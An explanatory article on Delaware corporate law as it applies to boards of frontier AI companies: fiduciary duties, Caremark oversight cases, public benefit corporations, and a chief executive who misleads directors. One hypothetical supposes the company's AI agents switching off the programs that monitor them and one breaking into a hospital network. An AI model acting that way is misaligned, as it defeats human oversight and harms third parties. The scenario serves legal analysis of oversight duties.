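# How boards oversee frontier AI companies and handle misconduct allegations against chief executives

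## Boards, chief executives and the legal forms of AI companies

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, oversees how that person runs the business and can dismiss them. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and what their chief executives decide to build and release can affect many people who own no shares and elect no directors. Boards in the industry have also had to decide how to respond when someone accuses the chief executive of misconduct. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days.

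The law that governs such episodes is mostly ordinary company law, and much of it is older than the companies.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders elect the directors of a US corporation but do not run it. The directors, acting together as the board, are in charge of the business. Officers, led by the chief executive, manage it from day to day and answer to the board. Every state has some version of the rule that puts the board in charge, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. The most important version here is Delaware's, section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, which puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise.

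Shareholders cannot directly dismiss a chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause, and hope that the replacements dismiss the chief executive. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need cause to remove them. The board can act much faster. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of them can carry a decision, unless the company's rules set other numbers.

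A board can also hand a task to a committee of its members. Under section 141(c), a committee may consist of a single director and may use the board's powers except to change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A board could therefore let a committee dismiss the chief executive, if its bylaws allow. For sensitive matters, directors form a special committee of people with no stake in the outcome. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes one at MPower, a student-loan company that needed cash within days. Two of its existing lenders offered a rescue, and one of those lenders had two people on the board. The board gave the decision to three other directors, who hired their own law firm and financial adviser.

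### What directors owe, and how courts check

Directors owe the corporation two main fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Directors who approved a ten-billion-dollar data centre after a five-minute call, without seeing the contract, would probably breach it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. A director who steered a chip order to a supplier she secretly part-owned would breach the duty of loyalty. This duty also includes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems and act on warning signs.

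Whether directors owe damages depends partly on which duty they breached. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's plain-language guide, explains that courts usually find a breach of the duty of care only where there was gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can also exempt directors from paying any damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones. Shareholders who want money from directors therefore have good reason to frame their complaint as one about loyalty.

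Courts also start from a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. A judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted with due care and in good faith. The rule would protect a board that delayed a model's release after studying the safety tests and lost customers to a rival as a result. It also covers hiring and firing executives, so it protects directors whether they dismiss a successful chief executive or keep a bad one.

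Courts review directors' decisions more closely when the directors have conflicts of interest. When directors sell control of a company, judges normally ask whether they acted reasonably, a middle standard known as enhanced scrutiny. A director with interests on both sides of a deal may have to prove that it was entirely fair. The standard a court applies therefore often depends on whether directors are independent, meaning that they have no ties to management or to the matter at hand that could sway their judgment. A retired engineer who had never worked or invested with the chief executive would normally qualify.

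Harder cases involve friendship and money made together. *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (2026), an article on the directors' liability blog The D&O Diary, reports that courts and investors increasingly look beyond formal titles to personal relationships, old loyalties and the practical ability to refuse. Delaware's legislature has moved in the opposite direction for listed companies. Under section 144, if the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence tests, the director is now presumed to be disinterested in a transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs substantial, specific facts to overcome the presumption. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amended section in February 2026, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The section concerns conflicts over an "act or transaction", which describes a contract with the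 chief executive better than an inquiry into his behaviour, so the older questions about personal ties probably still matter for investigations.

When directors harm a company, the legal claim belongs to the company. The board decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. For example, a pension fund that owns shares in a chipmaker might sue the directors for ignoring reports of illegal exports. Any damages would go to the chipmaker, not the fund.

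### Three legal forms

Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary corporation, so its directors must seek to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so serves that goal. Shareholders can sue on their own behalf or on the company's behalf (derivatively). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

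A public benefit corporation also has shareholders and seeks profit, but Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

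The statute does not let outsiders sue directors on the basis of an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can go to court over how directors balance competing interests, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $1 trillion, shareholders would need a stake of $20 billion to sue. If the same company were listed, they would need only $2 million, which a modest fund could hold alone.

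Suits over balancing decisions are hard to win, because directors satisfy their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The MPower decision is the first written ruling on how this protection works when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. The rescue would have raised the two lenders' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the committee that approved it. They conceded that its members were independent but complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. As Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains, that complaint covered only the financial side. The shareholders never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about the company's other two obligations, so Cook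 dismissed the case.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have broader duties than other directors, yet under this ruling they are, if anything, harder to sue for performing them badly. It is unclear how far this protection covers a decision to keep or dismiss a chief executive. A dismissal over safety seems to involve the balance the statute describes, while one over faked expenses may not. Even then, the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors.

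A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its mission. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman was the board of a nonprofit. *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), the leading Delaware case, arose from a family dispute over a charitable foundation. Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", but that judges should defer to their decisions much as they defer to those of a business's directors.

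The state's Attorney General sues on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. In the Kirby case, the Attorney General objected that this left the public dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that Delaware law plainly put the burden on the Attorney General, and a Court of Chancery decision published by Delaware Courts (2026) restates that role. Directors can sometimes sue as well. The Kirby court let ousted directors challenge the man who had removed them, and in California, according to a case note by the law firm Severson, a director who sues over a breach of charitable trust can continue the suit after losing their seat. The law on nonprofits is the least settled of the three. *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mead and Pollack, 2016) observes that scholars and judges have long disagreed about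 how much deference nonprofit directors deserve and who should be able to sue them.

### Why Delaware, and who is outside it

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but are Delaware corporations, as are more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *DEXIT*, an article by the law firm Husch Blackwell on companies leaving the state. Santistevan, Mencher and Dunshee (2026), writing for another law firm, attribute Delaware's dominance largely to its Court of Chancery, a specialist court without juries that can decide urgent cases in days or weeks, and to the many earlier rulings that let lawyers predict its decisions. A ruling within weeks is very useful when a board and a chief executive disagree about who is in charge.

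Delaware's hold on incorporations is loosening. Santistevan and colleagues count more than 50 public companies that left in two years, and Delaware's share of new listings fell from 81% in 2024 to nearly 70% in 2025. Among leading US AI developers, the clearest example of a company incorporated elsewhere is xAI, maker of the Grok models. It was a Nevada corporation when it signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). SpaceX, its new owner, is a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Developers based abroad, such as China's DeepSeek, come under their own countries' company law.

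Texas lets a company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Massive Merger Has Big Texas Ripples* (2026) put the SpaceX and xAI merger at $1.25 trillion, 3% of which is $37.5 billion. Shareholders who seek damages must also generally show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers, which a legal expert told The Texas Tribune (2026) is difficult. Nevada's test for damages is similar. Both states differ from Delaware less on plain carelessness, which Delaware charters can already excuse, than on alleged serious failures of oversight, for which Santistevan and colleagues think Delaware directors run the greater risk.

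### What directors can find out

Even with these rules, every board depends for information on the chief executive it is supposed to oversee. Outside directors usually have other work and meet a few times a year. They learn most of what they know about the company from its officers, and the chief executive has a large say in what the officers tell them.

Section 141(e) of Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but the state's guide adds that directors should read critically what management gives them. Critical reading can help them find a mistake in a report, but it is much less useful when the report leaves out the problem.

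In an old, small-scale example, the Kirby foundation's directors met infrequently for decades while one man ran it. In 1984 Fred Kirby secretly made his wife and four children members of the foundation, with the power to elect its directors. He told his fellow directors, who were his siblings, two years later, and that summer the new members voted them off the board. The court did not doubt that he had deceived his siblings, but it found no financial harm to the charity and no personal profit, and left him in control. Directors of an AI company may find oversight even harder, since knowing what to ask about a model's test results can take technical knowledge.

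People outside the boardroom have less evidence to work with. Court rulings are the best evidence of what the law is, but weaker evidence of what happened. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the MPower account above is largely the losing side's version. Records of past investigations are more detailed about the facts, but the company has usually paid for the investigation and chosen how much to publish. Company statements come from people defending a position, even where securities law punishes falsehoods. Witnesses who testify under oath risk a perjury charge, but in a lawsuit they often favor one side and may be recalling events from years earlier.

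Governing documents set out who can formally appoint and remove whom, but some of the important ones are private. Shortly before Anthropic filed for its listing, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that outsiders could not read the agreement governing the trust that elects most of the company's directors. Statutes establish what companies must report, which may differ from what they do report, and incident reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to record. Statistical studies can compare hundreds of boards, but very few of those boards oversee a frontier AI company, and a correlation between a type of board and a good result does not show which caused the other.

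## What courts require of a board that oversees a company

Directors who get most of their information from the chief executive will sometimes miss serious wrongdoing. Delaware courts have been deciding for sixty years when directors are liable for what they missed. None of the leading cases involves an AI developer, but a court would start from them if shareholders sued an AI developer's board.

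### From Allis-Chalmers to a two-part test

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders of a manufacturer sued its directors because employees had broken antitrust law. The shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the violations, though nobody claimed that they actually knew. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the directors, holding that they did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion. A board could take that to mean that it need only wait for problems to be reported to it.

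Chancellor William Allen rejected such a broad reading in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark provided treatments such as home drug infusions and had contracts with doctors, some of whom sent it patients. Federal law forbids companies to pay for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients, who are covered by public health insurance. According to one indictment, Caremark paid a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone, partly under a consulting agreement that involved almost no consulting. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and shareholders tried to recover the money from the directors.

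Allen only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he used the opinion to set out what directors must do. They must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information about its business and legal compliance. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise anyone without such information. He left the details of the system to the directors' judgment and accepted that people could still mislead a board with a good system.

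In this ruling, the best known on board oversight, Allen also set a very high bar for liability. Only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show a lack of good faith. Caremark had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a hotline, and experts had told the board that its practices were lawful. Allen therefore thought the claims extremely weak, and the directors would very probably have won if the case had not settled. He approved a settlement consisting largely of promises about procedure, including a compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year. The shareholders' lawyers received $869,000.

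The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged breaches of money-laundering rules, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006), and shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors. According to the opinion published by Delaware Courts, the shareholders conceded that the directors had faced no "red flags", but argued that the bank had no proper monitoring system. The bank did have a system, although it had failed, and the court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

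The court also stated the test that judges still use, quoted in H2O's online casebook chapter *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had one but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, which amounts to bad faith. A director who skims a safety report and misses the point is careless, but one who understands from the report that the company is breaking the law and does nothing about it acts in bad faith.

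Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care. *Stone* made it part of the duty of loyalty, so a charter cannot exempt directors from damages for oversight failures, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out. But shareholders must prove something much worse than carelessness.

### Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's

For a long time Delaware's courts dismissed every claim of this kind, according to H2O. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream company Blue Bell Creameries. Blue Bell had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion.

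The lower court had dismissed the suit because managers and outsiders sent the board reports about the company's operations, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Management had received test results showing listeria in some plants, but board minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that directors have great discretion over how they monitor a company but must at least try. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical", and the directors could not let managers decide what to tell them about it.

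Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, a much larger company with several lines of business. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors heard about it only when managers chose to raise it, and that after the first crash they treated the matter mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim proceed on both parts of the test. She also wrote that the board had "publicly lied" about how it monitored the aircraft. Another article on JD Supra suggests that this remark may have encouraged the $237.5 million settlement that followed. The board had to supervise safety itself even though federal regulators supervised Boeing closely.

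The two McDonald's rulings of 2023 came from a single suit over sexual harassment at the company. In January, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against David Fairhurst, the former global head of human resources (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023). Shareholders alleged that workers had filed coordinated complaints with the federal employment regulator and staged a walkout in 30 cities, that Fairhurst's department had ignored complaints, and that he had harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do, though generally only within their own areas of responsibility. They must gather information, deal with warning signs and report them to the board. According to Goodwin (2023), another law firm, this was the first time a Delaware court had expressly held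 that officers owe this duty.

At an AI developer, that would make the head of safety responsible for reporting dangerous test results upward. A chief executive's area of responsibility is the whole company.

In March Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the harassment they knew about. The company had hired consultants, rewritten policies and introduced training, and the board had fired both Fairhurst and the chief executive. Directors who respond badly to a warning may have been careless, but they have not consciously ignored it. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the dismissal ended the whole suit.

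### Why most claims fail

Fairhurst escaped because of a rule about who may sue, which a Duane Morris (2023) headline called "demand futility." An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must first ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be futile. Asking is futile if at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves or lack independence from someone who does. Once the McDonald's directors were cleared, only they could decide whether to sue Fairhurst.

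Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* gives this rule and the need to prove bad faith as the main reasons claims fail. The two reinforce each other because shareholders must describe specific facts about what directors knew before they can question a witness or demand the company's emails, and without evidence of bad faith they also struggle to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Any sign that directors discussed the problem tends to defeat the claim.

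The claims that survived had better evidence than most, and Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about boards and self-improving AI, describes several. The audit committee of Kandi, which makes parts for electric vehicles, failed to act on years of warnings from its auditors. A subsidiary of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and AmerisourceBergen's board allegedly ignored years of warnings, including a Department of Justice subpoena. The resulting penalties totaled $885 million. Shareholders of Clovis Oncology alleged that directors had ignored signs that managers were overstating how well the company's main drug worked in clinical trials. The Clovis case is probably the closest to AI, since a developer could overstate safety test results in much the same way.

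The Blue Bell and Boeing cases both settled before a trial could establish what the directors had known, so the allegations against them remain unproven.

In 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* that the business judgment rule protected a supermarket company's directors who had suspended and later dismissed the chief executive. After a trial, the judge found that they had acted in good faith. The rule does not cover a failure to act, although the standard for inaction is also very lenient, according to H2O. A board that has received repeated warnings about its chief executive therefore takes little legal risk by investigating, and a somewhat greater but still small risk by doing nothing.

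### Breaking the law and taking a risk

Almost all the successful claims involve companies that allegedly broke the law. When a company merely took a risk that went badly, shareholders usually lose. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the subprime mortgage market.

Shareholders invest in companies partly so that directors will take risks with their money, and judges worry that boards would become timid if courts punished every decision that lost money. But a Delaware corporation may pursue only lawful business, so a director who knowingly lets it break the law is disloyal to it, however profitable the violation is. A board may release an AI model that could lose a great deal of money, but it may not skip a legally required safety report, even if the penalty would be smaller than the cost of a delay.

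The clearest example involving software is SolarWinds. In 2020 hackers got into thousands of its customers' networks through its software updates, and shareholders alleged that the directors had failed to oversee cybersecurity. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed. According to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, the lower court accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers. The shareholders still lost because they could not show bad faith. Shareholders suing an AI company's directors would therefore have to show bad faith even if they convinced a judge that AI safety is mission critical.

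### Applying the test to an AI developer

Suppose a frontier AI company uses its own AI agents to write software. For months, engineers find that agents are switching off the programs that monitor them. The chief executive knows this but leaves it out of her reports to the board. Then an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the company pays heavy damages, and shareholders sue the directors.

A court would look first for a system that brings safety problems to the board. If directors discussed safety only when the chief executive raised it, the case would resemble the one against Blue Bell's directors. If they had a safety committee that met regularly, a claim under the first part of the test would probably fail, even if the committee was ineffective.

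The second part depends on what the directors were told. They cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them, and Allen wrote in *Caremark* that a board may assume employees are honest unless it has grounds to suspect deception. So a chief executive who hides a problem well also protects the directors from liability. That protection weakens if they have reason to distrust her. If three engineers had written to the board about the agents and the directors had only forwarded the letters to the chief executive, shareholders would have a much better case, particularly if her earlier reports had turned out to be false.

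Shareholders would also have to show that the failure caused the loss. If the agent got into the hospital through a flaw that no monitoring would have caught, the directors could argue that better oversight would have made no difference. The claim against the chief executive would be stronger, because she knew. But that claim would belong to the company, and the directors would decide whether to bring it if they were not at risk of liability themselves.

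AI safety seems likely to be "mission critical" in the sense of *Marchand* for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose business is its models. The Stanford post calls this plausible for companies whose main product depends on self-improving AI, but notes that no court has said so and that *Marchand* concerned an immediate physical danger in a regulated industry. JD Supra's *Why 'Mission-Critical' Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* says that courts' growing expectations extend to young industries such as cryptocurrency and cannabis. The argument is harder to make for Google's parent, which has many other businesses, though Boeing and AmerisourceBergen also had more than one. The Stanford post argues that a diversified company may even be more exposed if the same self-improving system runs behind all its products, since one failure would spread to all of them.

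Courts have not listed what a reporting system must contain. Blue Bell's and Boeing's alleged failings suggest a rough minimum:

- a committee responsible for the main safety risks
- a regular place for them on the board's agenda
- a rule that managers must report serious problems promptly
- minutes showing that directors discussed what they heard

An AI developer's managers would presumably report on tests for dangerous abilities, thefts or attempted thefts of models, and incidents involving the company's own agents. The Stanford post recommends that directors of companies with self-improving AI also regularly receive documents on how the system works, which changes need a human's approval and how the company would handle an incident. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, because a system that rewrites itself could otherwise leave managers with nothing to audit. These are a scholar's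 recommendations, and a board that ignored one of them would not necessarily breach its duty.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that judges would ask whether directors made a sustained effort to understand how the company monitors its risks, and whether the board rechecked that its experts deserved its trust. Judges would not have to decide whether the technical work was good. Matera (2026), a law professor, expects AI to make good faith harder to demonstrate, because some of the monitoring will run on opaque systems. But those systems also produce detailed records, which could help either side.

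The legal minimum is low. A board that spent an hour on safety each quarter and recorded it in the minutes would probably defeat a claim that it had no oversight system at all, even if the directors understood little of what they heard. The meetings would protect the directors less if the minutes also recorded problems that nobody followed up. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* draws that lesson for AI from a recent Delaware decision about TransUnion, a credit bureau.

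All of this is still prediction. The Stanford post, written no earlier than December 2025, says nobody had yet brought an oversight case over self-improving AI. Shareholders have sued companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, but those suits mostly allege that the companies misled investors. A ruling on whether a board properly oversaw the safety of an AI model would be new.

### Catastrophic risks that break no law

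An AI developer could cause a disaster without breaking any existing rule. Suppose the law requires it to publish and follow a safety plan. The company publishes a weak plan, follows it, and releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Would the directors have breached their duty of oversight by failing to ask about that danger?

According to the Harvard post's reading of the SolarWinds decision, a risk may be mission critical even if no law covers it, provided that the company depends heavily on the activity, the risk is widespread, and industry standards or other non-binding rules call for action. The SolarWinds judge wrote that one might have to "envision an extreme hypothetical" before directors became liable for a risk of this kind. The post argues that a severe AI risk could be such a case.

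Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor at UCLA, has opposed extending *Caremark* in this way because directors weigh risks all the time and judges are poorly placed to do it for them. He was writing about environmental and social risks, but his objection would apply to AI as well. The Stanford post takes a middle position. It notes that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law, so it advises company lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a matter of compliance. According to the post, the strongest case against directors would be one in which they approved a design after hearing that it would make a system impossible to monitor.

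The sceptics describe current law more accurately. The "extreme hypothetical" was a passing remark in a case that the shareholders lost, which makes it a weak basis for a new duty. But mass deaths caused by an AI would be a very extreme case, and a court might well be reluctant to call directors loyal if they had knowingly ignored the danger.

New statutes may make the dispute less important. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks, so a board that knowingly let managers ignore those requirements would be tolerating a breach of law. A missed report would not prove bad faith by itself, according to the Stanford post. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly, so shareholders could also argue that directors who ignored safety had abandoned a legal obligation.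 The directors would probably reply that this is a complaint about how they balanced competing interests, and the statute governing public benefit corporations makes such complaints very hard to win.

Even a successful suit would come after the disaster. Boeing's settlement was large for a case of this type, but an AI catastrophe could cause damage worth many thousands of times as much, which no group of directors could pay for.

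### What shareholders can find out

Shareholders need evidence before they sue, and their main source is section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose. Blue Bell's shareholders used it to get the minutes that never mentioned listeria, and Boeing handed over some 630,000 pages. After the Boeing decision, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to keep records of their safety work that they could produce when shareholders asked.

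In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which narrowed the company records that shareholders can demand. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) approvingly describes this change as limiting "vexatious" requests. Before the change, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and text messages when formal records were inadequate. The law now mostly limits shareholders to a list of formal documents, including the charter, board minutes, materials the board received in connection with its decisions, recent financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must also describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing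 evidence that the specific record is essential.

Under the change, shareholders of the imaginary AI company could obtain the board's slides but probably not the engineers' messages to the chief executive. If she kept the problem off the slides, shareholders would find no sign that she had known about it. This makes it harder to discover when a chief executive has misled the board.

SB 21 also created the protections for conflicted transactions in section 144, which shareholders of Clearway Energy challenged in court. Their case had begun with a demand for records in 2024, the company's lawyer told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*. The Supreme Court's ruling against them covered only sections 1 and 3 of the bill, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). The court decided whether the legislature had unlawfully taken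 powers away from the Court of Chancery and whether it could eliminate claims that had already arisen, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. Neither question concerned the inspection of records, so the court did not examine the new limits on inspection, which remain in force.

The ruling does matter for older transactions. The section 144 protections also cover deals made before the bill, unless a suit was already pending or a shareholder had demanded records before 17 February 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Certifies Constitutional Challenge To SB21 Safe Harbor*.

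### Who controls the lawsuit

A board can sometimes regain control of a lawsuit even after a court has let shareholders bring it. In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed boards to appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors, which investigates the claim and may ask the court to dismiss it. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. Even then, the judge may apply his or her own business judgment and let the suit continue, which is unusual because judges normally defer to directors.

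A court may reject a board committee whose members have personal or professional ties to the people it investigates. In 2003 the Court of Chancery refused to let a committee of Oracle's board end a suit over insider trading. Both its members were Stanford professors, and the people they had to investigate included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university. The leading AI companies recruit from similarly small circles, so their boards may find it hard to assemble a committee that a judge would consider independent.

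Very few oversight claims reach trial, but one against Meta's leaders did in July 2025. Meta, then called Facebook, had promised the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 that it would protect users' data. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for breaking that promise, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of users. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other current and former directors and officers of knowingly allowing the violations, and sought about $8 billion on the company's behalf. Because the promise was part of a binding federal order, they could present the case as one about breaking the law.

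The parties settled on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The settlement was $190 million, a little over 2% of what the shareholders had sought. The judge never ruled on whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

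## What the law says about a chief executive who misleads the board

A board that thinks its chief executive has misled it may have to decide within days whether that person can stay. The rules for that decision are mostly different from those for shareholder suits over failed oversight, which can take years.

OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid, but "not candid" is not a legal standard. A single false statement by a chief executive can raise at least four legal questions: whether she breached a duty to the company, whether the board may dismiss her, whether she is owed severance pay if it does, and whether investors can sue. Each question has its own test, so the answers can differ.

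Suppose an AI developer wants to add three features to its model. An internal safety panel has approved one and is still testing the other two. Marsh, the chief executive and one of seven directors, tells the board that the panel approved all three. She may have misread the panel's email, or she may have known her statement was false.

### What a chief executive must tell the board

Officers are agents of the company, meaning that they act on its behalf and under its control. Agents must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that matter to their work or that the person they act for would want to know. Marsh therefore has to volunteer important facts as well as answer questions truthfully. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises US law, takes the same view of senior executives. The Delaware Court of Chancery quoted the institute on this point in its 2026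 ruling on Demoulas, the supermarket chief executive. The ruling also cites older cases under which directors have an "unremitting obligation" to deal candidly with one another, so Marsh owes candor both as an officer and as a director.

The duty covers only material facts. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), Delaware's Supreme Court considered what is material to a board. John Haley, chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, negotiated its merger with Willis, an insurance broker. His directors knew that he would run the combined company and probably earn more, according to *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). Shareholders alleged that he never told the board about a proposal from a large Willis shareholder that could have raised his pay fivefold, according to Potter Anderson's *City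 of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*.

The lower court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court revived it. The majority asked whether the information was relevant and important enough to affect how directors made their decision, and thought the proposal was. *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* (Sherry, 2020) reports that one justice dissented because the directors already expected Haley to get a raise. The court was ruling on allegations, so it did not find that Haley had done anything wrong.

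Marsh's statement would easily meet that test if the directors were voting on whether to release the features. It might not if they had left release decisions to management and she mentioned the panel in passing. She could also use the dissenter's argument if the directors' meeting papers included the panel's actual decision. Haley's alleged silence concerned his own pay, though, and the law firm Morris James points out that there are few rulings on what directors must tell each other. Any prediction of how a court would treat a false safety report is therefore partly a guess.

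If the company sued Marsh, it would have to prove that she probably breached her duty. A knowing falsehood would breach the duty of loyalty. Sincerely believing that the features were safe would probably not help her, since the directors were entitled to make the decision on true information. A careless error would breach only the duty of care, and only if it was grossly negligent. Announcing the panel's decision without opening its report might be grossly negligent, but misreading one ambiguous email would not be. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse officers from some claims over carelessness, but not from claims that belong to the company.

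The company could recover the money it lost because of the falsehood. If a director checked with the panel the next morning and the board held back the two features, the company would have lost almost nothing, and suing would hardly be worthwhile even if Marsh had lied.

The company may also struggle to establish what Marsh said. In a case about the pipeline company Columbia, the chief executive spoke separately to three directors about a potential buyer's interest. The court, in a passage quoted in the Demoulas ruling, observed that such meetings help a chief executive control what each director learns, because directors cannot hear one another's questions. If Marsh had described the panel's decision in six phone calls, the directors might remember six different accounts, and there might be no minutes. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded from *Haley* that directors should ask negotiators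 about conflicts of interest rather than wait for them to disclose them. Directors could also ask a safety panel directly what it approved.

### Dismissal without cause

A board usually doesn't have to prove anything to dismiss a chief executive, because company bylaws commonly let directors remove an officer at any time by majority vote. A chief executive who challenges the decision has to show that the directors did something wrong.

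The Demoulas case is the most complete recent example. Arthur T. Demoulas ran Market Basket, a New England chain of ninety supermarkets with almost $8 billion in annual revenue. In 2012 he told directors that there was "only one boss in the company", and he resisted requests from later directors for budgets and a succession plan. In spring 2025 three outside directors, a majority of the board, heard rumors that his allies were preparing an employee walkout. They suspended him, hired a law firm to investigate and dismissed him in September.

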